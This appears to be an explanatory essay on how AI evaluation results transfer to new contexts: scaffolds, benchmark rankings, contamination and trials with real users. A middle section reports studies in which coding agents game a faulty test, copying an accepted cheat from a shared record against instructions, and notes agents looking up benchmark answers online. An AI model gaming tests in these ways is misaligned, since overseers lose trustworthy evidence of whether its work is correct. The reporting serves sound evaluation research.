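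Chatbots pose an extra difficulty because what users write depends on the model's replies. Suppose an old model answers health questions at once, while a new one first asks about other symptoms. The new model will receive longer and more detailed messages than any in the old logs, so the model under test partly determines the distribution of conversations. A sepsis model can also change what doctors do, but it doesn't directly affect the patient's symptoms.

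This argument shows that the evidence for a forecast from past use has to come from outside the mathematics, such as from a record of earlier forecasts that came true. It doesn't show that such forecasts will fail. Hospitals can't prove that next year's patients will resemble this year's, but some of their forecasts are good. Mukundan and colleagues also accept that a bounded workflow may justify a distribution. A company that sends every supplier contract through the same process could probably defend a distribution for next month's contracts more easily than the operator of a public chatbot could for next month's questions.

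### From a benchmark score to a consequence

Even a sound estimate in each context may not support a decision. Reynolds considers arguments with several steps, for example that a benchmark score predicts the quality of drafts, that lawyers correct the drafts, and that the final work is therefore good enough to use. His central claim is that there can be good evidence for each step but none for the whole argument.

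In his first example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from an application that searches for its own sources. Both results can be true even if a fifth of the final memos omit a controlling case, an earlier decision that the court must follow. The benchmark didn't test the search, and the lawyers were looking for false citations rather than missing ones. Because the two studies measured different things, multiplying their percentages gives a meaningless number.

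According to Reynolds, makers of legal-research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations because they drew on trusted databases. A later evaluation found that two major products each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

A prediction chained from several studies can also be wrong when the studies do match. Suppose two systems each draft 1,000 memos. The system with the higher benchmark score produces 100 defective drafts and the other produces 400. Reviewers catch 450 of the 500 defective drafts, or 90%. Applying that rate to the higher-scoring system predicts that reviewers will miss ten of its defective drafts. But suppose its errors are mostly omitted cases, which reviewers rarely notice, while the other system's are mostly invented citations, which they easily spot. If reviewers catch 60 of the higher-scoring system's defective drafts and 390 of the other's, they miss 40 and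 ten, so the benchmark ranking is correct for the drafts but reversed for the final memos.

In symbols, let *B* be the benchmark result, *D* the state of the draft and *Z* the state of the final memo. The prediction needs

*P*(*Z* | *B*) = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *P*(*Z* | *D* = *d*, *B*) × *P*(*D* = *d* | *B*)

A study of review that pools all systems gives only *P*(*Z* | *D*). Using it in place of *P*(*Z* | *D*, *B*) is justified if, once the state of the draft is known, the benchmark score doesn't help predict whether review will succeed. Here the score does help, because the better system's defects are harder to catch.

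Reynolds then works through a full example with invented results. A law firm in Ontario wants an application to draft memos on two employment questions: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice an employee should get. The firm tests the application on 200 past requests of each kind, from a later period than those used to develop it. Before seeing any output, two lawyers list the authorities each memo must cite. The firm decides in advance that it will accept a use only if the final defect rate is below 3% with 95% confidence and no memo cites a source that can't be found.

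On termination clauses, 38 of 200 drafts had defects, but only one did after review. The upper limit on the true defect rate after review was 2.35%, so this use passed. When the researchers added irrelevant cases to the search results, two final memos had defects and the upper limit rose to 3.11%, so the result was inconclusive. On notice periods, 52 drafts had defects and 18 still did after review, so that use failed. The same review procedure cut defects by 97% for termination clauses and 65% for notice periods, so the firm could not apply a single rate of human correction to both.

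The firm can now authorise one use based on local evidence, but it still doesn't know whether the original benchmark predicts defects. It tested a single application, so the benchmark score was the same for all 400 requests and couldn't explain which ones failed. To find out whether the benchmark is predictive, the firm would need to test several different systems.

### Four ways to limit the problem

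One remedy is to claim safety or competence only for stated uses. Xian and colleagues sketch a specification for a pharmacy chatbot that covers up to 12 turns of conversation, typing errors, missing patient information and drug interactions, and requires the chatbot to refuse requests for prescription drugs. A tester can turn each item into a few measurements without guessing how often situations outside the specification will occur. Trials of AI systems already work this way in principle. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) extends their results only to specified people, tasks, periods, settings and implementations, and only if the assumptions behind the extension are plausible.

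Restricting the claim to a stated purpose is probably the best option for a pharmacy or a law firm. It works much less well for the developer of the underlying model, whose customers are paying for a model with many uses. Mukundan and colleagues warn that a limit that appears only in technical documentation may have little effect on what people do, and want interfaces and staff procedures to enforce it. An attacker will ignore a stated purpose. Reynolds adds that an evaluator can rescue a failed claim by narrowing it until it passes. Setting the claim before the test makes this harder, but the claim may still be too narrow to be useful.

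Sampling from logged use suits a developer that wants an average across all conversations. Logs contain requests that no test writer would invent. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the average for the period the logs cover. The developer can also oversample rare contexts and give those cases less weight in the average.

Logs chosen for convenience don't have this advantage. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) found that the average from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users graded every response, was about as biased as a typical opt-in online survey. A larger sample did not remove the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. A random sample of all traffic avoids that problem but still describes an older model's users. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds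 over time* (2026) reports that coding was the top use of Claude in February 2026, at 35%, but was increasingly moving from the chat service to other software. A chat log would represent less and less of it. Replaying old conversations with a new model can test some of these forecasts, but it can't supply uses that have yet to appear.

For severe harms, a developer may care more about the worst plausible context than about the average. A model that helps an attacker in one context is dangerous however rare that context is today. Testing for the worst case doesn't require an estimate of how common each context will be, so it fits Mukundan and colleagues' advice to use scenarios when no distribution is defensible. However, testers can only try contexts they think of, so the worst result they find is only a lower limit on how bad the results can be.

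Picking the worst of many results also exaggerates the problem. If a model is 90% accurate in each of 20 contexts and a tester tries 100 cases in each, the lowest score will typically be about 84% by chance. The tester can correct this by using one set of cases to choose the worst context and another to measure accuracy there. Even then, the result doesn't show how many people will encounter the failure. A developer that judged every ordinary use by the worst context would withhold models that work well for most users.

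The last option is to mark which contexts the evidence doesn't cover, as ecologists do when they leave blank the parts of a map outside its training data. Reynolds labels each claim supported, defeated or unresolved, and lists the changes that would reopen it, such as a new model or database. This can accompany any of the other approaches, and it prevents evaluators from substituting a good average for a test that nobody ran. But the labels depend on someone having described the contexts finely enough, and an evaluator can fill in every field of Reynolds's form and still have poor evidence.

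A developer that releases a model to the public makes it available in nearly every context at once, including those labeled "unresolved." That label is most useful to someone who can act on it. For example, the Ontario firm can avoid using the application for notice-period requests, and a developer can leave a tool switched off until it has tested the model with it.

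## Experiments that move language models to a new context

When a risk model moves to another hospital, the patients, equipment and staff all change at once. An experimenter can change one part of a language model's surroundings while keeping the model fixed, so any difference in the score beyond chance comes from that change. Recent experiments have varied the scaffold, the other agents a model works with, and the tasks.

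### The same model in different scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize, puts a model into turn-based puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal. The score is based on how many actions the model takes on each level compared with how many people took on their first attempt. A model gets 100% if it finishes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

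In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark and 7.8% on a semi-private set. OpenAI writes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that these results were puzzling because the same model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. It traced part of the problem to ARC Prize's standard scaffold, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the score on the public games rose to 38.3% with a sixth as much output, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026).

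Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, went much further with the same model. Their scaffold, Schema, has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games. The researchers reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. This inflates the total somewhat, but the second attempts are unlikely to account for much of the 82-point rise.

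The gap persists in newer models. The table gives scores on ARC Prize's standard scaffold and on a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The GPT-6 Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the others are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
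| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no score reported |

GPT-6.2 Astra beats Gemini 4 Argon on both scaffolds, but its lead shrinks from about 20 points on the standard scaffold to 2.5 on the adapter. Comparing scores from different scaffolds can even reverse the order. Argon's 97.5% on the adapter is higher than Fable's 81.2% on the standard scaffold, but Fable leads by 31 points when both use the standard one. News coverage made a similar mistake in September, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits of its own reporting. The coverage compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard scaffold, a gap of 92 points. The gap was 55 points when both used the standard scaffold.

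The scaffold also changes how much other settings matter. On the standard scaffold, raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum lifted its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. On the adapter, the same change lifted it from 98.4% to 98.6%, and TNW reports that the model scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for improvement, but a tester who had used only the standard scaffold would have badly overestimated how much extra reasoning helps on the adapter.

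ARC Prize defends the standard scaffold by arguing that comparisons are fair only without provider-specific settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is a good reason when the purpose is to compare models, but a customer whose own product keeps the model's reasoning learns more from the adapter score. A dangerous-capability test has to estimate the most a model can do, and taking the standard score of 13% as the limit of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability on these games would have underestimated it by more than 80 points.

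These games depend on remembering earlier moves, so they probably exaggerate how much a scaffold matters for ordinary questions. Effects elsewhere are smaller but still substantial. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collect cases in which adding a missing tool raised scores by more than 10%. They also found that an airline customer service benchmark understated the abilities of leading agents by nearly 50% because its tasks contained errors and ambiguities. That benchmark measures how often an agent succeeds on all five attempts at a task. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that a small change to the prompt made an agent better across several environments, so improvements need not be specific to one benchmark.

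### Agents that see other agents' work

A model that works in a team also reads what the other agents have written. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how this affects cheating. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code was faulty and failed correct code. An agent could pass that test only by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

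Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, they could open a shared record of their teammates' code. If the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The model and the rule were the same throughout.

Most of the cheating seems to come from the text that agents read rather than from their being on a team. The team instructions included a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to single agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated. When he removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 cheated. Agents also copied a cheat in 72 of 84 cases when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt, and in all 84 when the record attributed it to a teammate. Testers could therefore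 supply such a record without running a whole team.

Vaid favors the explanation that an accepted cheat works as permission. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so the label did matter. But 68% is still very high for something the record described as disallowed. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw the cheats went on to cheat. Permission can't explain those cases. The record also shows agents a method that passes the test, which probably accounts for much of the remaining copying.

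How often a model cheated with no cheat in the record was a poor guide to how often it cheated when the record contained one. With no cheat in the record, GPT-4.1 cheated in 9% of cases and GPT-5.6 Terra in 17%. With a single accepted cheat there, GPT-4.1 cheated in 86% and Terra in 58%. GPT-4.1 therefore looked slightly more honest than Terra in the first condition and much less honest in the second. With 78 agents in each group, the first difference may be chance, but the second is not. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases with an accepted cheat in view. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern between the two companies in a different set-up, where the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The two studies tested different model versions, so their results are not directly comparable, but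 the contrast is a reason not to treat either ranking as general.

Whether the habit persisted also depended on context. On a second problem with an empty record, 32% of agents cheated if their first record had also been empty, and 70% cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and nothing was labelled "accepted". Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the networks' second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

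Testing models one at a time would have missed nearly all of this. But the evidence is narrower than the large number of agents suggests, because every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results are precise only for that kind of task.

### Rankings and levels

The ranking of models on a test can carry over to a new context even when their scores do not. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on a test, and 60%, 50% and 40% in a customer's product. The ranking is the same, but every score is 30 points lower in the product. A customer who used the test to choose between the models would choose correctly, but one who relied on the best model to be right nine times out of ten would find it right only six times out of ten.

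Researchers usually measure agreement between two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. With five models, swapping one neighbouring pair in otherwise identical rankings lowers it to 0.9. At 0.3, the best model on one benchmark can be fourth on the other.

Bandel and colleagues ran five agent designs with five language models on six benchmarks, without adapting the agents to each benchmark. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 between the benchmarks' rankings. Some benchmarks could therefore replace one another, while others would lead a customer to a different choice. A low correlation may mean that two benchmarks require different abilities, rather than that an ability failed to carry over.

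*AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of visual tasks for agents, offers some support for that explanation. Its rankings correlated at 0.44 to 0.67 with three general tests of reasoning about images, charts and science. But its spatial planning section correlated at 0.895 with the physical track of a separate interactive benchmark, across 12 models. A ranking seems to carry over better when the two tests require similar work. Noise may also explain part of the difference, since the comparison used samples of only 150 to 250 questions from the general tests, and chance errors in scores weaken correlations.

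*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) compares rankings and levels most directly. Running an agent through a full benchmark can cost hundreds of dollars, so Ndzomga tested whether results on a subset of tasks could predict the full score. He used eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds, fitted the prediction on some agents, and applied it to others.

When the method left out one agent at a time, it predicted the ranking (a correlation of 0.95) and the scores (*R²* = 0.90). When it left out every agent that used a given scaffold, *R²* fell to 0.65, but the predicted ranking still put about 90% of pairs in the right order. On a web browsing benchmark, *R²* fell below zero, so guessing the average score for every agent would have been more accurate, but the correlation between predicted and actual rankings stayed above 0.90.

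These results come from the best of six ways to choose tasks, so an evaluator who had to pick one in advance might do worse. New scaffolds may not fully explain the low *R²*, because it was even lower, at 0.54, when Ndzomga split the agents at random and had fewer to learn from. The tasks also all came from the same benchmark, and the full score included the subset used to predict it. The study therefore shows that rankings can be predicted much better than score levels for new agents and scaffolds, but not that either can be predicted for tasks from outside the benchmark.

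A reproducible benchmark score can still mislead about a model's level of performance in practice. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that software project maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-Bench, a test of fixing bugs. A model that passes 80% of the tasks might produce acceptable code for only 40%, though the model with the highest score could still be the best choice.

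Patel and colleagues propose that leaderboards should rank agents by "predictive validity", meaning how well a ranking on known cases forecasts the ranking on new ones. They suggest three tests, from mild to severe: random held-out cases, whole categories left out in turn, and cases with changed wording or irrelevant details added. Their benchmark covers industrial maintenance, so the second test might rank agents on chillers and see whether the order holds for hydraulic pumps. This is internal-external cross-validation with types of machine in place of hospitals. They then combine the results in a score for each agent *c*:

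PV(*c*) = α × mean − β × *σ* − γ × IQR

The mean is the agent's average on known cases, *σ* is how much its rank varies across the three tests, and IQR is the interquartile range of its scores on individual cases. An agent therefore scores lower if its rank or its case scores vary more. Patel and colleagues have not yet set the weights α, β and γ, which they plan to fit to data.

This would improve on ranking by the average alone, but it would not show how far success rates fall on new cases. The leaderboard would have perfect predictive validity even if every agent's success rate halved, as long as the order stayed the same. A developer that needs to know how often an agent will make a harmful mistake would also have to report how many percentage points the success rate fell.

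### Public and hidden items

A model may also do well on a test because the answers were in its training data, which researchers call contamination. An agent with web access can instead look up the answers during the test. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that found solutions to cybersecurity challenges in online blogs, and others that went to the website hosting the benchmark's data. New, unpublished questions remove both advantages.

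For this reason, ARC Prize reports leading scores only on semi-private or fully private tasks (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). On the standard scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The difference might be due to contamination or to harder games in the semi-private set, and the scores alone cannot separate the two.

Patel and colleagues report a larger comparison from a competition with 149 teams on their maintenance benchmark. Teams could see their scores on public cases, and the organisers then ran the entries on hidden ones. In the planning track, average scores were 11.3 points lower on the hidden cases, but the ranking carried over moderately well, with a correlation of 0.69 between the public and hidden rankings across 20 teams. Those teams had only eight different public scores among them, which makes a close match harder to achieve.

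In the execution track the correlation was −0.13, but only 13 teams had scores in both, and the 95% interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45. The public ranking could have been moderately informative, useless, or misleading.

Like NIST's secret datasets, hidden questions from the same designers guard against memorised answers but don't provide a new context.

### Tests at outside hospitals

In Xian and colleagues' audit of biomedical foundation models, developers had tested only 9.8% of the models at external sites, even though such sites exist in medicine. The most common evidence of robustness, used for a third of the models, was similar performance on several datasets. Xian and colleagues consider this a weak substitute, because the relationship between the datasets is usually unknown. Two datasets with different names may come from similar patients or the same kind of scanner.

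Some of these models learn from millions of patient records and generate possible future records. To estimate the chance that a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, such a model might generate 100 futures for that patient. If 60 include a readmission, the estimated risk is 60%. In Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026), Bedi, Fries and Shah warn that this simulated frequency may not match the rate among real patients. They want developers to check calibration, look for shortcuts such as discharge codes, and test the models on very different patients without retraining. A model that can answer many medical questions therefore needs the same tests as a single-purpose risk score.

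### The case from broad training

A serious argument against these comparisons with hospitals is that they mislead. Zech's pneumonia model learned from two sources, so identifying which one an image came from could greatly improve its predictions. A large language model learns from text by millions of people and organisations, and a clue that works for only one of them helps little with the rest. Its training text also covers most trades, diseases and legal systems. On this view, few contexts are new to it in the way a second hospital was new to the X-ray model.

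General ability should help a model even in surroundings unlike anything in its training data, because it should still be able to form, test and revise hypotheses there. ARC-AGI-3 provides some of the best evidence that models can do this. Its designers deliberately made the games unfamiliar, and GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. On the adapter, it scored at least 98% at every reasoning setting from medium to maximum.

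This also suggests a different reading of the scaffold experiments, in which GPT-5.6 Sol could play these games all along but a scaffold hid the ability by erasing the model's reasoning. If most low scores in new contexts have similar causes, engineers can fix them by repairing the set-up. An X-ray model that has learned to recognise the wrong thing is harder for a hospital to repair.

In 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison of general-purpose models with specialised clinical tools. The general models did better on exam questions, on HealthBench (a set of health conversations marked against criteria written by doctors) and on queries from real clinicians. The clinicians wrote these queries for their own purposes, so the general models' lead was not limited to tests made by benchmark designers. A developer who had predicted from the exam results that the general models would also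 lead on real queries would have been right.

This argument is strong for comparing capabilities. A hospital risk score has a much narrower range than a frontier model, and it would be a mistake to apply its failure rates to one. But leading on all three tests only shows how a model ranks against others. A model could lead with 95% on exam questions and 70% on real queries, and a clinic would need to know the second figure. Success with clinicians' queries also doesn't show how well a model works when patients use it themselves, and measuring that requires trials with human participants.

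A model can be familiar with a subject but not with every situation within it. Public text doesn't contain a company's private rules or a policy it will adopt next month. If the correct answer depends on either, the model's general ability helps only if the scaffold supplies those facts. Pretraining on satellite images had similarly uneven results. It closed most of the gap between familiar and withheld countries when Presto had to find cropland, but almost none of the gap when Presto had to identify the crop.

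The argument is weakest for conduct. Programming is among the subjects language models know best, yet one entry in a shared record took GPT-5.6 Luna from rarely cheating to nearly always cheating. Greater ability offers no obvious protection, because an agent has to be fairly capable to copy a cheat successfully. Vaid notes that models readily adopt solutions they see in their prompts, which is normally a useful skill. Broad training alone clearly doesn't ensure that a model follows the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 did follow it, and differences in alignment training may partly explain why.

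How far general ability will extend is also hard to predict. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers can predict some regularities in deep learning, such as better performance with more computing power, but that these predictions typically hold only in closely related settings. That limit would also apply to the prediction that new contexts will rarely matter.

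### Contexts picked by the experimenter

These experiments can all prove that a change of context can alter a score. They are much less informative about how often that will happen in use, because the researchers chose the contexts. Vaid needed a task on which honest work fails, and he planted the first cheat in most of his experiments. The 94% comes from teams in which the first cheats arose without a planted example, but Vaid had still given those agents a faulty test and told them that code passing the visible tests is accepted. To estimate how much cheating to expect in a company's agent teams, one would also need to know how often their tests are faulty and how often a first cheat gets through.

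An artificial context can understate a problem as well as exaggerate it. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents copied 48 of 84 cheats that other agents had written, but only 11 of 84 that the experimenters had written. A tester who used only invented examples would have underestimated the copying rate by a factor of about four.

For the same reason, a prediction interval calculated from these results would have little meaning. The difference between Schema's 82-point gain and the provider adapter's 30-point gain compares two chosen scaffolds on one benchmark, so it isn't an estimate of the between-site variance across the scaffolds that customers use. Ndzomga's data come closer to a sample, since one of his benchmarks included agents on 23 scaffolds that various developers had submitted. But people who enter a leaderboard try to do well on it, so their scaffolds may suit its tasks better than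 an ordinary company's would.

A developer could get a more representative estimate by randomly sampling the scaffolds its customers already use and running the new model in each before release. The sample would still miss scaffolds that people build once they have the model, and Schema shows how much difference one such scaffold can make.

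## Trials with real users

The experiments on scaffolds and agent teams had no human users. In most deployments, a person decides what to tell the model, whether to believe its answer and what to do next. People can introduce errors or correct the model's mistakes at each step, and a benchmark run without users measures neither effect.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so Thai clinics photograph patients' eyes to look for early signs of damage. Nurses sent the photographs to an eye specialist, who often took one to two weeks to reply. Google had developed a deep-learning system that detected this damage about as accurately as specialists and could give a result on the spot. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, describe what happened when nurses at 11 clinics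 used it.

Google's system rejected photographs below a set quality. Lighting varied between clinics and nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review. Google's earlier validation on 25,326 images from Thailand's screening programme included only gradable images, so it could not have revealed this problem. If a system accepts 80% of images and grades 95% of those correctly, only 76% of patients get a correct result on the spot.

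Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays, because the system had to upload every image. One nurse said that the clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

The system's accuracy did not reveal these problems, because a system can be highly accurate and still send people on unnecessary journeys. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 patients in the national programme between December 2018 and March 2020, reports an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease.

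Google fixed part of this without changing the model. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes an amended protocol in which specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's records, instead of automatically seeing every such patient. Nurses could also identify positive cases immediately, which led to quicker referrals. But the fieldwork had no control group, so it can't show whether patients were better off overall.

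### Medical advice for the public

The Thai nurses gave the system a photograph, but a chatbot user has to describe the problem in words. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested how well members of the public do this. They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors, and asked what condition the patient might have and what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

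Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

Transcripts of the conversations show that users often left out symptoms the model needed, and that they did not reliably pick the right condition from the several the models tended to suggest. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in around 70% of conversations, so the identification rate had fallen by about 25 percentage points by the time the model replied. It fell by at least another 35 points between the reply and the user's final answer. A model that asked more questions would help only with the missing symptoms.

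Neither exam-style medical questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. This is a problem for developers, because simulated users are the cheapest substitute for real ones before release.

The percentages are out of date because all three models are from 2024, and the participants acted out a scenario rather than describing their own symptoms. The design is still useful because it tests the model alone, people without the model, and people with it on the same cases. Testing only the model would have suggested that it could greatly improve the public's decisions.

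### Experienced programmers

In early 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, ran a trial with 16 highly skilled developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average (Becker, Rush et al., 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

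The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts a cut of 38%.

The raw averages differed by 34%. The tasks randomly assigned to AI were slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and adjusting for this reduced the slowdown to 19%. Random assignment makes groups equal only on average, so small trials often need corrections of this kind.

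Screen recordings and interviews suggest some reasons for the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They also had a lot of knowledge about their projects that the AI lacked, and the slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best. Other trials had found large time savings on simpler or less familiar work. Becker and colleagues cite one by Peng and colleagues, in which programmers wrote a basic web server, and one that Paradis and colleagues ran at a company.

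The 2025 result no longer applies to current tools. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026).

| Trial | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, basic web server | 56% less | not given here |
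| Paradis and colleagues, company task | 21% less | not given here |
| METR, February to June 2025 | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |
| METR, from August 2025, original developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| METR, from August 2025, new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR (2026) considers the newer figures unreliable and thinks the true time savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

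Random assignment can't correct for tasks that developers hold back, because those tasks are never randomized. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of all tasks and 60% on the other half, for an average of 35%. If developers hold back half of the tasks with large savings, the trial will measure a saving of only about 27%.

Asking people how much AI helps them is a poor substitute for a trial. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. The same people estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, perhaps because it had led them to take on less important tasks. In the 2025 trial, developers' estimates of their own speed were wrong by about 40 percentage points.

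METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them all to make the same model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours of work to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot compares the two models on this one task but doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

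### Patients in clinical trials

Some trials have found a clear benefit to patients. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a trial by Heinz and colleagues in adults who had depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Symptoms fell more among people who used a generative AI chatbot than among people on a waiting list. The trial does not show whether the chatbot was better than a human therapist, and some of the improvement may have come from the expectation of help.

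The same benefit did not appear in two other populations. A chatbot for people in the period around childbirth showed no benefit for anxiety or depression (Shroff, 2026, *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*). In Kenyan primary care, decision support from GPT-4o did not significantly reduce treatment failures within 14 days (Pkhakadze, 2026, *Key Finding*). A non-significant result can be compatible with a modest benefit, so the Kenyan trial doesn't show that the tool was useless.

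Small differences between products can matter too. In Hwang (2026), *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs*, 15 clinical experts rated four language models on 60 questions from patients, and GPT-4o scored highest for accuracy and safety. The researchers used GPT-4o to build two chatbots with the same medical knowledge base, but gave only one the patient's own clinical data. They randomly assigned 45 dialysis patients at three South Korean hospitals to one of the chatbots or to standard care.

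After four weeks, patients with the personalised chatbot had fewer unmet needs for information about medicines and diet than patients with the general one (an average of 2.93 against 3.86 on a five-point scale). They also did better than patients with standard care, but with only 14 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. Patients with the general chatbot appeared to do slightly worse than those with no chatbot, even though it ran on the model the experts had rated highest.

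Google tested its medical system AMIE in a primary care clinic, and Schaekermann (2026), in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, presents the results as encouraging. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the study ran at one hospital with no comparison group. Without one, the study can't show whether patients did better than they would have with a doctor alone. Doctors watched all 98 conversations and never had to stop one on the preset safety grounds, but by the rule of three, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be about 3%.

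### What randomisation establishes

Randomly assigning access to AI makes the groups with and without it alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured. If the trial runs properly, a difference in results beyond chance must come from access to AI. If people choose for themselves whether to use AI, the difference may arise partly because early users were already more skilled or motivated. The audits of sepsis software had a similar weakness, since the hospitals differed in many ways besides the one under study.

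A trial can measure the effect of having access to a model or the effect of using it. If only half the people with access use the model, and it improves their decisions by 10 percentage points, the average effect of access is 5 points. A hospital deciding whether to buy the model needs the 5-point figure, unless it can persuade more staff to use it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends making the effect of access the main result and reporting the effect of use separately.

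AI trials can also go wrong in ways that drug trials rarely do. People in the control group can open a free chatbot at home, or colleagues can give them AI-written templates. A developer may update the model halfway through the trial, so early and late participants receive different treatments. The guidelines therefore advise researchers to keep the model version constant and record what participants actually use.

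Even a perfect trial covers only its own context and model version. The guidelines list reasons its result may not carry over: volunteers may be unusually comfortable with technology, tasks may be shorter and tidier than real work, and a carefully configured model may differ from the one customers get. A tool can also help novices but not experts. That may partly explain why the programming trials disagree, though their tasks and tools also differed.

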